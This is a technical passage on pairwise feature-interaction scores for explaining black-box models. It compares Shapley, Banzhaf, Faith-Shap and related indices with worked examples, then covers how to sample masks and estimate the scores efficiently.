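Suppose a model outputs 12 if all four of its features are present and 0 otherwise. For any pair, the second difference is 12 when both other features are present and 0 in the other three contexts. If each of the other features is kept independently with probability $q$, the average second difference is $12q^2$. Under the table of weights, the Möbius coefficient is the value at $q = 0$, which is 0, and the Banzhaf score is the value at $q = 1/2$, which is 3. The Shapley interaction score averages $12q^2$ uniformly over $q$ from 0 to 1, which gives 4.

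| Scores reported | Each single feature | Each pair | Total for the full input | $R^2$ on all 16 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius, up to pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 12 | −0.24 |
| Banzhaf value and interaction | 1.5 | 3 | 24 | – |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −3 | 3 | 8.25 | 0.67 |
| Faith-Shap | −2.4 | 3.6 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Shapley value and interaction | 3 | 4 | 36 | – |
| k-SII | −3 | 4 | 12 | 0.29 |

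The total is the sum of four single scores, six pair scores and, for Faith-Banzhaf, an intercept of 2.25. In the two rows without an $R^2$, the scores are separate averages that don't form a surrogate, and their totals are two or three times the model's actual output.

Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and k-SII all share out exactly 12. They also agree on the Shapley value. If an analyst splits each pair score equally between its two features, every feature ends up with 3:

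- Shapley-Taylor: $0 + \frac{3 \times 2}{2} = 3$
- Faith-Shap: $-2.4 + \frac{3 \times 3.6}{2} = 3$
- k-SII: $-3 + \frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 3$

This holds for any value function. The three methods divide the same Shapley value differently between a feature's effect alone and its effects in pairs.

### Deriving Faith-Shap from the regression

The weights in a pairwise regression determine which index its coefficients estimate. Tsai and colleagues define Faith-Shap as the solution of the KernelSHAP regression with pair terms added, using the same weights $\mu(S)$ and the same two constraints.

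In the four-feature example, the formula for $\mu$ gives 1/4 to a mask that keeps one feature, 1/8 to a mask that keeps two and 1/4 to a mask that keeps three, a ratio of 2:1:2. By symmetry, all single features have the same score $a$ and all pairs the same score $b$. The empty mask fixes the intercept at 0, and the full mask requires $4a + 6b = 12$, so $b = 2 - \frac{2}{3}a$. The surrogate's predictions are then:

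| Features kept | Number of masks | Weight of each | Prediction | After substituting for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $a$ | $a$ |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | $2a + b$ | $2 + \frac{4}{3}a$ |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | $3a + 3b$ | $6 + a$ |

The model outputs 0 on all of these masks, so each prediction is also an error. The weighted sum of squares is

$$8a^2 + 6\left(2 + \tfrac{4}{3}a\right)^2 + 8(6+a)^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $\frac{80}{3}a + 64 = 0$, so $a = -2.4$ and $b = 3.6$.

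Pair scores large enough to reach 12 on the full input would make the predictions too high when only two or three features are present, so the negative single scores compensate by lowering those predictions. No feature ever lowers this model's output, so a score of −2.4 does not mean that the feature counts against the outcome.

If the regression instead weights all masks equally and has no constraints, its coefficients are the Faith-Banzhaf scores. Patel and colleagues, drawing on a 1992 theorem by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman, show that the pair coefficients then equal the Banzhaf interaction index. The single-feature coefficients generally differ from the Banzhaf values. In the example, each coefficient is −3, while the Banzhaf value is 1.5. An analyst who fits the previous section's regression without a penalty or extra kernel, using masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2,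 is therefore estimating Banzhaf interactions.

Other weights define other indices. Tsai and colleagues show that, when all weights are finite, only a two-parameter family of weights treats features symmetrically and always gives zero to a feature the model ignores. This family includes the weights for masks that keep each feature independently with the same probability, which Baniecki and colleagues use for images and captions. Any other finite weighting by mask size will, for some models, assign an effect to a feature that has none.

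### The axioms behind the main proposals

The four conditions that determine the Shapley value allow more than one set of scores once pairs are included. In the four-feature example, any score $a$ for each feature and $b$ for each pair with $4a + 6b = 12$ will add up to the total and treat the features alike. Each proposal therefore adds another condition, and some drop the requirement that scores add up to the total.

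| Method | Scores sum to the change in output | Best second-order fit | Condition that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | No | No | Recursion |
| Banzhaf interaction | No | Pair scores only, equal weights | Merging |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | No | Interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Yes, Shapley weights | Fit |
| Faith-Banzhaf | No | Yes, equal weights | Fit and merging |

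k-SII also sums to the change in output, but it's not in general a best fit under the Shapley weights. Möbius coefficients up to order two sum to the change in output when the larger terms are absent or cancel.

The recursion condition defines the interaction between two features as the first feature's score when the second is always present minus its score when the second is always absent. In the example, three features share 12 when the fourth is always present, so each gets a Shapley value of 4. When the fourth is always absent, each gets 0, so the interaction between each of them and the fourth is 4. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens used this condition in 1999 to characterise both the Shapley and the Banzhaf interaction indices. Tsai and colleagues object that the condition mainly serves to guarantee a unique answer and that it gives up the requirement that scores add up.

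Dhamdhere and colleagues' interaction distribution condition applies to models that are pure products, like the one in the example. Under this condition, a joint effect of several features contributes to the scores of smaller sets only when those sets are of the highest order that the explanation includes. Single features therefore get 0 and each of the six pairs gets 2. The single scores keep a simple meaning, but the pair scores include all effects of order two or more.

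Faith-Shap replaces such conditions with a requirement of fit. Kim and Lee (2026) argue in *TT-FSI* that this makes it the principled choice when fidelity matters, because neither the Shapley-Taylor nor the Shapley interaction index guarantees the best approximation. But Faith-Shap guarantees the best approximation only under its own weighting of the masks. When all 16 masks in the example are weighted equally, its $R^2$ is 0.38, compared with 0.67 for Faith-Banzhaf.

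### Objections that turn on larger joint effects

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for inflating joint effects. Take a model that adds three features, each worth 1, and then adds $c$ when all three are present. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, for a total of $3c/2$. Correcting the single scores as in k-SII restores the right total but leaves each feature with $1 - c/6$, which is negative when $c$ exceeds 6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print $1 - c/3$, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

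Faith-Shap gives exactly the same scores as k-SII in this model, so the objection applies to it as well. The objection matters if the single scores are meant to show what each feature does alone, but it matters less if the scores are meant to predict the model's output on partly masked inputs, because a large three-feature effect then has to be reflected in the single and pair terms.

Threshold rules expose a different weakness. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least $k$ of five features are present:

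| Features needed | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The features mostly replace one another when the rule needs only two of them and mostly depend on one another when it needs four, so the Faith-Shap and Banzhaf scores change sign. Each of the other two indices gives the same score for all three rules. A second difference is +1 when exactly $k-2$ other features are present and −1 when exactly $k-1$ are. The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, so these values cancel and the score is zero. The Shapley-Taylor index always gives slightly more weight to the smaller contexts, so its score is positive.

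Dhamdhere and colleagues use the majority rule to argue for their Shapley-Taylor index. They find it implausible that pair scores should be zero for a rule that depends entirely on combinations. Patel and colleagues reply that the index misses the sign of the interaction. Their argument is sound, although their published formula for the Banzhaf score puts the change of sign one feature too high. But Banzhaf scores are also zero for a majority of five, and an analyst who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that the features don't interact.

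In Tsai and colleagues' main example against the Shapley-Taylor index, eleven people work on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. A group of two or more produces 1 per member, minus a penalty $p$ for every pair. Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible explanation would give each person about 1 and each pair about $-p$.

| Penalty $p$ | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf interaction |
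|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

Faith-Shap also gives each person 0.95, while Shapley-Taylor gives 0. The disagreement comes almost entirely from very small groups. When nobody else is present, adding a second person makes the task possible, so the second difference is $2 - p$. This case gets 18% of the total weight in the Shapley-Taylor index, 10% in the Shapley interaction index, 4.5% in Faith-Shap and 0.2% in the Banzhaf index. At $p = 0.2$, the full team's output happens to be 0, and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0 even though smaller teams produce up to 3.

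The example is a fair criticism if the explanation is meant to describe groups of typical size. Still, a Shapley-Taylor score of 0 for one person accurately measures what that person achieves alone.

Faith-Shap also has a drawback. Its pair scores depend on the highest order in the explanation, so scores from explanations of different orders are not comparable. In the four-feature example, each pair has a score of 3.6 when the explanation stops at pairs. If the analyst adds three-feature terms, each pair score becomes −2.4 and each triple gets 6. Shapley-Taylor pair scores also change, from 2 to 0, while the Banzhaf interaction scores stay at 3 and the Shapley interaction scores stay at 4. Tsai and colleagues consider this dependence on order an advantage because it adapts the scores to the terms available.

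### The case for Banzhaf interactions

Patel and colleagues argue for the Banzhaf interaction index from four axioms and prove that no other index satisfies them all:

- **Symmetry:** relabelling the features doesn't change their scores.
- **Merging** (their term is generalized 2-efficiency): if two features become one, the merged feature's interaction with a third is the sum of their separate interactions with it.
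- **Limit condition:** the score of the full set of features is its Möbius coefficient.
- **Monotonicity:** if a pair's second difference rises in some contexts and falls in none, its score rises.

The merging axiom is the main property that distinguishes Banzhaf from Shapley interactions. In the four-feature example, merging two features leaves a product of three. The Banzhaf interaction between the merged feature and either of the others is 6, the sum of the two scores of 3 before merging. The Shapley interaction is also 6, but the two scores before merging were 4 each, which sum to 8. Merging reduces the number of features, and the Shapley weights depend on that number.

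Patel and colleagues motivate the axiom with an example from text. One program might treat "isn't" as a single feature while another splits it into "is" and "n't", and the explanation should not depend on the split. They tested this on a random forest trained on the census data, which records education twice, as a category and as a number. For one person, the Shapley interactions of the two columns with marital status were −0.032 and 0.123, which sum to 0.091, but the interaction was 0.161 after merging the columns. For another person, the sum was −0.018 and the merged interaction was −0.077.

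These gaps show that the choice of features can noticeably change Shapley interactions in a real model, but not that the Shapley scores are wrong. The test takes its expected value from the merging axiom, and someone who accepts the Shapley index's weighting of contexts has no reason to expect the scores to satisfy that axiom.

To test monotonicity, Patel and colleagues changed one leaf of the census tree, lowering the output for married, well-educated people with little capital gain from 0.67 to 0.01. For the person at the start of this section, the second difference with education at 13 rose from 0.33 to 0.99, and the Banzhaf score rose from 0.51 to 0.84. Set-QII, an alternative measure that resets both features at once and records the fall in output, stayed the same because the change didn't affect the output for the full input or for the input with both features reset. The Shapley interaction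 index also passed, so the test supports using second differences but not Banzhaf weights in particular.

Patel and colleagues took their text examples from film reviews. In the first version of the paper, they explained a random forest with 73% accuracy. In one review, "not" and "bad" each had a negative score, but their interaction was strongly positive. In another, "not" had a negative score and "funny" a positive one, and their interaction was negative. In a later version, they replaced the forest with the language model BERT, which reached 89% accuracy. For a review ending "it is not a bad movie", "not" and "bad" had weak individual scores and a strong positive interaction. "Couldn't" and "stop" showed the same pattern in another review.

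The examples show what single-feature scores leave out, but they are limited evidence for the Banzhaf index, because Patel and colleagues picked a handful of reviews and did not show that other interaction indices would have missed the same pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues found similar effects with the Shapley-Taylor index. For instance, in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in a sentiment model's output.

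### Which index suits which purpose

To predict the output when features are missing, the analyst should use a regression-based index whose weights match the masks of interest. Faith-Banzhaf suits masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2, and its weighted version suits other probabilities. Thies and colleagues use Faith-Banzhaf scores to explain CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Faith-Shap is preferable if the surrogate must match the model's output exactly on the full and empty inputs, or if masks that keep very few or nearly all features matter most.

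If the scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, the candidates are Shapley-Taylor, k-SII and Faith-Shap. Shapley-Taylor is the easiest to explain when each single-feature score should mean "what this feature does on its own". Faith-Shap describes partly masked inputs better, but its single-feature scores may not correspond to any effect the feature has. k-SII is convenient when Shapley interaction scores are already available. Plain Shapley or Banzhaf interactions are unsuitable because their totals have no fixed relation to the prediction.

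The Möbius coefficient isolates a pair's own term by excluding every larger joint effect, and it needs only four queries. But those queries remove all the other features, and a model may behave oddly on a two-word text or a nearly blank image. For a question about the actual input, the right number is the second difference with all the other features present. In the four-feature example, that is 12, while the Möbius coefficient is 0.

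The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices can both **rank pairs by their average interaction**, and neither depends on the explanation's highest order. Banzhaf scores are the better choice if the division into features is somewhat arbitrary, as with word pieces. With many features, however, they mostly reflect contexts in which about half the features are present. The Shapley interaction index spreads its weight evenly over context sizes, so it gives more weight to nearly complete inputs.

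An analyst who has fitted a proxy model can compute several of these indices without querying the black box again. Thies and colleagues' tree-based method supports up to ten. If the proxy is accurate and the indices differ widely for a pair, that pair's interaction depends strongly on the other features, and the second differences in a few specific contexts will describe it better than any average.

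## Choosing how many masks to query and which ones

An interaction score computed from a sample of masks is an estimate that varies from sample to sample. How much it varies depends on how many masks the analyst queries, how the analyst draws them, and which formula converts the model's outputs into scores.

### Why pairs need more queries than single features

Suppose an analyst keeps each feature independently with probability $q$, queries $n$ masks and fits the pairwise regression without a penalty. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the residual, the part of the output that the surrogate cannot reproduce. If the residual behaves like random noise and $n$ is large, the variances of the estimates are about

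$$\frac{s^2}{n\,q(1-q)} \;\text{ for a single effect and }\; \frac{s^2}{n\,q^2(1-q)^2} \;\text{ for a pair.}$$

Here, a feature's single effect is its coefficient after the analyst subtracts $q$ from every column, which makes the coefficient equal to the feature's average effect over the masks.

| $q$ | Variance, single | Variance, pair | Masks for a standard error of $s/10$, single | Same, pair |
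|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4s^2/n$ | $16s^2/n$ | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.9 | $11s^2/n$ | $123s^2/n$ | 1,100 | 12,300 |

Pairs need more masks because a second difference compares four kinds of mask, and some can be rare. Of 1,000 masks drawn at $q = 0.9$, about 810 keep both features, 90 keep only the first, 90 keep only the second and 10 remove both. Those 10 masks account for about 81% of the coefficient's variance. Masks very close to the input therefore carry little information about pairs. If the regression uses only the full input and the single deletions, no mask removes both features and the data do not determine the pair's coefficient.

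Most black boxes return the same output for a repeated query, so the residual consists mainly of joint effects among three or more features, not measurement error. If a model of 30 features has no such effects, an analyst can recover every coefficient exactly from 466 suitable masks.

The formulas are only a guide because these leftover effects depend on the masks. For example, a leftover three-feature effect adds about 24 times as much variance to the estimate for two of those features at $q = 0.9$ as at $q = 0.5$. For a pair that includes none of the three, the same change in $q$ cuts the added variance by almost two thirds.

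Neural networks probably leave larger residuals than tree models. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed set of masks designed on the assumption that five or more features never interact. These masks gave very accurate Shapley value estimates for most tree-based models. But for a language model and an image model, the errors were 35 and 41 times those of the team's own method, OddSHAP.

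The number of coefficients also affects how many masks an analyst needs. *PolySHAP*, by Fumagalli and colleagues, applies a theorem that Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter proved in 2025. For a surrogate with $d'$ terms, it is enough to draw a number of masks of order

$$d'\log\frac{d'}{\delta} + \frac{d'}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

With probability $1-\delta$, the surrogate's weighted squared error is then at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible. With 30 features, adding all pairs raises $d'$ from 30 to 465, so the bound on the number of masks grows more than fifteenfold. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, and it covers the surrogate's predictions but not its individual coefficients. OddSHAP's default of ten masks per coefficient offers a rough working figure. At that ratio, a regression with all pairs would use about 4,700 masks for 30 features and 50,500 for 100.

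### How to draw the masks

The common schemes differ mainly in how many features their masks keep. The table compares three of them for 30 features. The last two rows leave out the empty and full masks because analysts normally query those anyway.

| Scheme | Masks that keep or remove just one feature | Keep both features of a pair | Keep exactly one | Keep neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over masks | almost none | 25% | 50% | 25% |
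| Uniform over mask sizes | 7% | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Shapley-weighted | 26% | 37% | 25% | 37% |

**Sampling uniformly over masks** means keeping each feature with probability 1/2. About 96% of the masks then keep between 10 and 20 of the 30 features, so the sample includes almost no nearly complete or nearly empty inputs. The mask columns are uncorrelated, which makes the effects of different features easy to separate.

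**Uniform over mask sizes** means drawing the number of features to keep uniformly, then choosing that many features at random. This makes features tend to stay or disappear together, with a correlation of about 0.29 between any two mask columns.

**Shapley-weighted** sampling draws each mask with probability proportional to its weight in KernelSHAP's regression. It favors very small and very large masks even more, and the correlation rises to about 0.5.

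Leverage scores offer a more principled way to choose masks. A mask's leverage measures how strongly the surrogate's prediction for that mask depends on the black-box model's output for it. In KernelSHAP's regression, all masks of the same size have equal leverage, and the total leverage is the same for every size. Sampling by leverage therefore means choosing a size uniformly at random, then choosing uniformly among the masks of that size. Nobody has found a closed formula for the leverage scores in regressions with pair terms, but *PolySHAP* reports that the scores change little when the regression includes interactions, and recommends the same sampling scheme.

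An analyst can change the sampling scheme and still estimate the same index. For example, with KernelSHAP's correction for uneven sampling, an analyst can estimate Faith-Shap scores from masks whose sizes are drawn uniformly. Thies and colleagues compared this scheme with Shapley-weighted sampling for estimating pairwise Shapley interactions on five models and found no consistent difference in accuracy.

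A refinement called the border trick avoids repeatedly drawing the same masks that keep very few or nearly all features. If the analyst expects to draw more masks of a given size than exist, they query each one once. With 30 features and 20,000 masks spread evenly over sizes, each size gets about 645 draws. Only 435 masks keep two features and 435 remove two, so the analyst queries all of these, along with those that keep or remove fewer than two. These 932 queries give the exact second difference of every pair in two contexts, with no other features present and with all the others present.

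According to *ShapleyOG* (2026), all these schemes fix their rules before the analyst sees any output, and they treat masks differently only by size, if at all. *ShapleyOG* chooses masks adaptively but estimates only single-feature scores.

### Pairing each mask with its complement

Many programs query each mask together with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the features the first one removes. This makes single-feature scores more accurate, but those scores contain no information about pairs.

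The words "not" and "bad" show why. With "funny" absent, the model outputs 0 for neither word, −1 for only "not", −3 for only "bad" and 2 for both. Subtracting complementary outputs gives $2 - 0 = 2$, the sum of the two Shapley values, and $-1 - (-3) = 2$, the value for "not" minus the value for "bad". The Shapley values are therefore 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

Suppose a second model has outputs 0, −6, −8 and 2. Both differences between complementary outputs are still 2, so the Shapley values are the same, but the interaction, measured by the second difference, is 16 instead of 6. The analyst can see the interaction only by adding complementary outputs. In the first model, the sums are $2 + 0 = 2$ and $-1 - 3 = -4$, which differ by 6.

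*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves the general result. Any value function splits into an odd part, which changes sign when the analyst swaps a mask for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N\setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N\setminus S)}{2}.$$

In the even part, whatever a feature adds when it joins one set, it subtracts when it joins the set of other features that were missing. The Shapley formula weights these two cases equally, so they cancel, and Shapley values depend only on the odd part. If the analyst subtracts 1/2 from each mask column, single-feature terms are odd and products of two columns are even. Pairing each mask with its complement then separates the regression into two independent fits, so variation due to feature pairs no longer affects the single-feature scores.

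*PolySHAP* proved a special case of this result earlier in 2026. The method adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression, then computes Shapley values by splitting each interaction coefficient equally among its features. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that these values converge to the true Shapley values whichever interaction terms the analyst includes. They also prove that, with complementary masks, plain KernelSHAP returns exactly the same Shapley estimates as a fit that includes all pairwise terms, provided there are enough masks to determine that larger fit.

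They confirmed this on 15 models with 8 to 101 features. Without paired masks, adding pair terms made the Shapley estimates more accurate, and adding three-feature terms improved them further. With paired masks, KernelSHAP and the second-order fit had the same errors, and only three-feature terms reduced them. KernelSHAP can run with as few as $d+1$ masks, whereas the second-order fit needs at least one mask per coefficient. An analyst using paired masks therefore has no reason to fit pair terms unless they want pair scores.

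Mayer and Wüthrich showed in *Shapley Values* (2025) that paired KernelSHAP is exact when a model has no interactions among three or more features. If only part of a model is this simple and the rest is separate and more complicated, paired KernelSHAP can be inexact even for the simple part. Paired permutation sampling, which adds features in a random order and then in the reverse order, remains exact for that part.

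OddSHAP fits single-feature terms and selected interactions among odd numbers of features, so it doesn't estimate pairwise interactions. With about 100 masks per feature, it had the best average rank of 11 estimators of single-feature scores across eight models.

Pairing has mixed effects on pair scores. Because the two fits are separate, leftover three-feature effects no longer disturb the pair coefficients. But each complementary pair of masks gives only one equation for the even part, so determining the coefficients for all 435 pairs of 30 features takes at least 872 paired masks, compared with 466 unpaired ones. Leftover four-feature effects also add about twice as much variance as they would without pairing, because they take the same value on both masks. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that pairing halves the number of independent observations and is not guaranteed to help, although it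 improved single scores on every dataset in their comparison.

### Estimating an interaction index from a sample

A regression is not the only way to estimate a pairwise index. The main alternatives differ in how much they learn from each query.

**Permutation sampling** adds the features in a random order and records second differences along the way. For the Shapley interaction index, each order gives a second difference only for pairs that are adjacent in it. With 30 features, that is 29 of the 435 pairs, and each order needs about 58 new queries. 5,000 queries are therefore enough for 86 orders, which give each pair fewer than six second differences on average.

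SHAP-IQ uses every model query to estimate the interaction of every pair. It rewrites the interaction index as a weighted sum of model outputs, with positive weights for masks that keep both features of the pair or neither, and negative weights for masks that keep exactly one. It then estimates this sum by averaging over random masks.

The drawback of this reuse is that the noise depends on the size of the outputs and not just on how much they change. For example, a model of 30 features that always outputs 1 has zero interactions, but the variance formula in Thies and colleagues implies that 5,000 independent masks drawn uniformly over sizes would give each pair a score with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Subtracting the output of the empty mask from all the others fixes this case, but it does not remove the noise from large single-feature effects.

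*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces this noise by sorting masks into groups. For each pair of features, it groups masks by how many other features they keep and by which of the pair they keep: neither, only the first, only the second, or both. It averages the model's outputs within each group, then combines the averages with the signs of a second difference. For the constant model, every group average is 1, so the score is exactly 0 once each group contains a mask.

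With 30 features there are 50,460 groups, but each query updates 435 of them, one for every pair. Random sampling rarely fills some groups, such as the one whose masks keep only the pair's two features. Kolpaczki and colleagues therefore query all of the smallest and largest masks (the border trick).

**KernelSHAP-IQ** returns to regression. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, showed that the Shapley interaction index is also the solution of a weighted least-squares problem, which had been an open question. The method works in two stages:

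1. It runs KernelSHAP to estimate the single scores $\phi_i$ and subtracts their predictions from the outputs.
2. It fits the remaining errors with one coefficient per pair. A pair's column is −1/2 for masks that keep exactly one of its features and 0 for all others.

In the second stage, a mask that keeps $t$ of the $d$ features has weight $1/\binom{d-4}{t-2}$. Masks that keep or remove at most one feature get a very large weight. The proof covers pairs when $d \geq 4$. For larger interactions, the method relies on a conjecture that has been checked numerically.

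KernelSHAP-IQ has been tested on models with 8 to 16 features, few enough to query every mask and compute the true scores. It was clearly more accurate than the other three estimators on models of bike rentals and California house prices. On a sentiment model with 14 words, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ estimated pair scores best. A simpler variant that fits single and pair scores in one regression does well with few queries, but its pair scores do not converge to the true scores as the number of masks grows.

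### Fitting a proxy and correcting its errors

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, combines a regression with SHAP-IQ's reuse of queries. As described earlier, it fits boosted trees to the masked outputs and computes the trees' interactions exactly. Let $\hat v$ be the trees' prediction. Interaction indices are linear in the outputs, so for any pair

$$I_{ij}(v) = I_{ij}(\hat v) + I_{ij}(v - \hat v).$$

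The first term is computed from the trees without sampling error. The second is the interaction in the trees' errors, which SHAP-IQ can estimate from the same queries. SHAP-IQ's noise grows with the size of the function's values, so its estimates are much less noisy for small errors than for the original outputs. In the 30-feature example, if no error exceeded 0.05 in size, the standard deviation would fall from 0.13 to at most about 0.006.

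With this correction, the scores become exact once the analyst has queried every mask, but the correction also adds noise of its own. For Shapley interactions among $k \geq 2$ features and masks drawn uniformly over sizes, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance is at most of order

$$\frac{M^2\, d^{\,k-1}}{n},$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the function that SHAP-IQ is applied to. For single scores, $\log d$ replaces $d^{k-1}$. The bound assumes that the analyst fits the trees on different masks from those used for the correction. ProxySHAP uses the same masks for both, because splitting them made the results worse in practice.

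In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction for pairs helped more as the number of queries grew and less as the number of features grew. With 35,000 queries, it still improved Shapley interactions for models with up to 90 features, but stopped helping Banzhaf interactions at around 35 features. Based on these results, Thies and colleagues suggest using the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. For larger models, they suggest it only when the number of queries is far above $d^{k-1}$, which meant more than 10,000 in their experiments with medium-sized models.

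The main ProxySHAP benchmark covers 54 datasets with between 12 and 1,776 features. It uses 30 inputs from most datasets and measures error as the squared error of the scores divided by the sum of the squared true scores. ProxySHAP was generally more accurate than earlier methods with both small and large query budgets. For pairs, the main exceptions occurred with large budgets on datasets with slightly more than 30 features, such as three with 33 to 36, where KernelSHAP-IQ could be more accurate.

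The proxy's settings also matter. With more than 1,000 features, 2,000 shallow trees worked much better than the default of 100 deeper ones.

Boosted-tree surrogates may have an advantage in this benchmark, because many of the black boxes are also boosted trees. Thies and colleagues point out that ProxySHAP also does well on neural networks and on artificial functions with known interactions. But every table with more than 25 features uses a boosted-tree model, because that allowed them to compute the true scores. The results above 1,000 features therefore show only that trees can approximate other trees at that scale.

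The image-text tests help fill this gap because their black box was CLIP, a neural network. Thies and colleagues explained 200 captioned photographs with two versions of CLIP, using about 60 to 72 features per example and 1,000 to 100,000 queries. The true interactions are unknown, so they added and removed features in the order suggested by the explanation and measured how quickly CLIP's output changed. For the same running time, ProxySHAP outperformed both the original linear regression and ProxySPEX, another tree-based method. The correction did not improve the result and made the calculation about ten times slower.

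The regression was at a disadvantage with small budgets because it had to estimate 2,629 coefficients for 72 features. Baniecki and colleagues had already found a way to get more data from CLIP. Because CLIP processes images and captions separately, an analyst can process a set of masked images and a set of masked captions, then compare every image with every caption. For one version of CLIP, 1,000 calls gave about 278,500 outputs.

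A proxy can also use known structure in the input. For molecules, Heidari and Rabusseau fit a surrogate whose parts are connected in the same way as the molecule's atoms. With as few as 50 queries, its single-feature scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact Shapley values. They caution that the surrogate may need more capacity when distant atoms interact strongly.

### When sampling is unnecessary

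If the model is a tree ensemble, an analyst with access to the trees can compute its interactions exactly. Under the marginal rule, the calculation compares the input with one background row at a time. Suppose a tree splits at an income of 50, the applicant earns 60 and the background row has 40. The tree uses 60 if the mask keeps income and 40 if the mask removes it, so the mask determines which branch the tree follows. If both incomes fall on the same side, the split does not depend on the mask. Each reachable leaf therefore requires the mask to keep or remove particular features, as in a proxy tree.

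A leaf affects a pair's score only if it has a requirement for both features. Let $c$ be the leaf's value, $u$ the number of features in the pair that must be removed, and $a$ and $b$ the numbers of other features that must be kept and removed. The leaf then contributes

$$\frac{(-1)^u\, c}{(a+b+1)\binom{a+b}{a}}$$

to the Shapley interaction index. For example, a leaf with value 6 that requires both features to be kept and one other to be removed contributes 3. The analyst adds up the contributions of all leaves in all trees, then averages over the background rows. Two features that never appear on the same path have an interaction of exactly zero.

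The computing time for each pair grows only linearly with the number of tree nodes. However, the method applies to the sum of the leaf values, which for a boosted classifier is usually in log-odds. Converting this sum to a probability creates interactions that the formula does not cover.

Sampling is also unnecessary when there are few enough features to query every mask. Muschalik and colleagues' open-source library, shapiq, can then calculate the indices exactly. For larger problems, it includes permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ. Thies and colleagues built their experiments on shapiq.

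Computing Faith-Shap can exhaust memory before it exhausts the query budget. According to Kim and Lee, shapiq's exact mode builds a matrix with a row and a column for every mask, which takes more than eight gigabytes for 15 features. Their algorithm avoids the matrix and handles 20 features in under ten seconds once the model outputs are available. Collecting those outputs takes about a million queries, or 29 hours at a tenth of a second per query.

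## Searching for pairs when there are too many to fit

An input with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. At the working figure of ten masks per coefficient, a regression that includes all of them would use about 50,500 queries. If only a few coefficients are far from zero, an analyst can find them with far fewer queries, provided the search doesn't discard them along the way.

### What sparsity saves

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero parts from a small number of measurements. If $s$ of $p$ candidate terms are non-zero, the theory suggests that the number of random masks needed is of order

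$$s \ln(p/s),$$

instead of $p$. With 100 features there are 5,050 single and pair terms. If 20 of them matter, the formula gives about 111, to be multiplied by a constant that depends on the masks and the noise.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives a rough idea of the constant from a simulation with four non-zero effects among 2,080 single and pair terms. It searched for them with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the term most correlated with the remaining error and refits. The search needed 64 to 72 measurements, nearly three times what the formula gives, while testing every pair separately took 2,016. At the same ratio to the formula, finding 20 terms among 5,050 would need about 300 masks. Real models are noisier and less sparse than this simulation, so 300 is better treated as a rough minimum.

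Some evidence suggests that language models are sparse enough. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) computed the interactions for 20 inputs and found a few large ones and many close to zero. Kang and colleagues used about 100 terms on average to describe film reviews of 256 to 511 words, but those terms explained 76% of the variance on unseen masks. The rest could come from a few terms that the search missed or from thousands of weak ones, and a better search would help only in the first case.

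### The lasso and the coding of the masks

The most direct sparse search is a lasso on the columns of the pairwise regression. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{z}\big(v(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i |\beta_i| + \sum_{i<j}|\beta_{ij}|\Big).$$

This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, whereas a ridge penalty only shrinks them. Which coefficients stay nonzero depends on how the analyst encodes the masks.

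Suppose the masks keep each feature with probability 1/2, with 1 meaning kept and 0 meaning removed. The product column $z_iz_j$ then has a correlation of 0.58 with each of its two features and 1/3 with every product column that shares a feature with it. With 100 features, there are 196 such product columns. Using $x_i = 1$ for kept and $x_i = -1$ for removed makes all these correlations zero. For masks that keep features with another probability $q$, subtracting $q$ from each 0/1 column before multiplying also makes them zero.

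With uncorrelated columns of equal variance and enough masks, the lasso treats every term separately. It moves each coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$ and drops those smaller than $\lambda$. In −1/+1 coding, the review "Funny, not bad" becomes

$$v = 0.5 + x_{\text{funny}} + x_{\text{not}} + 1.5\,x_{\text{not}}x_{\text{bad}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the lasso selects the correct three terms but shrinks the last coefficient to 1.2. In this coding, a pair's second difference is four times its coefficient, so the estimate is 4.8 instead of 6. Refitting the selected terms without a penalty brings the estimate back to 6.

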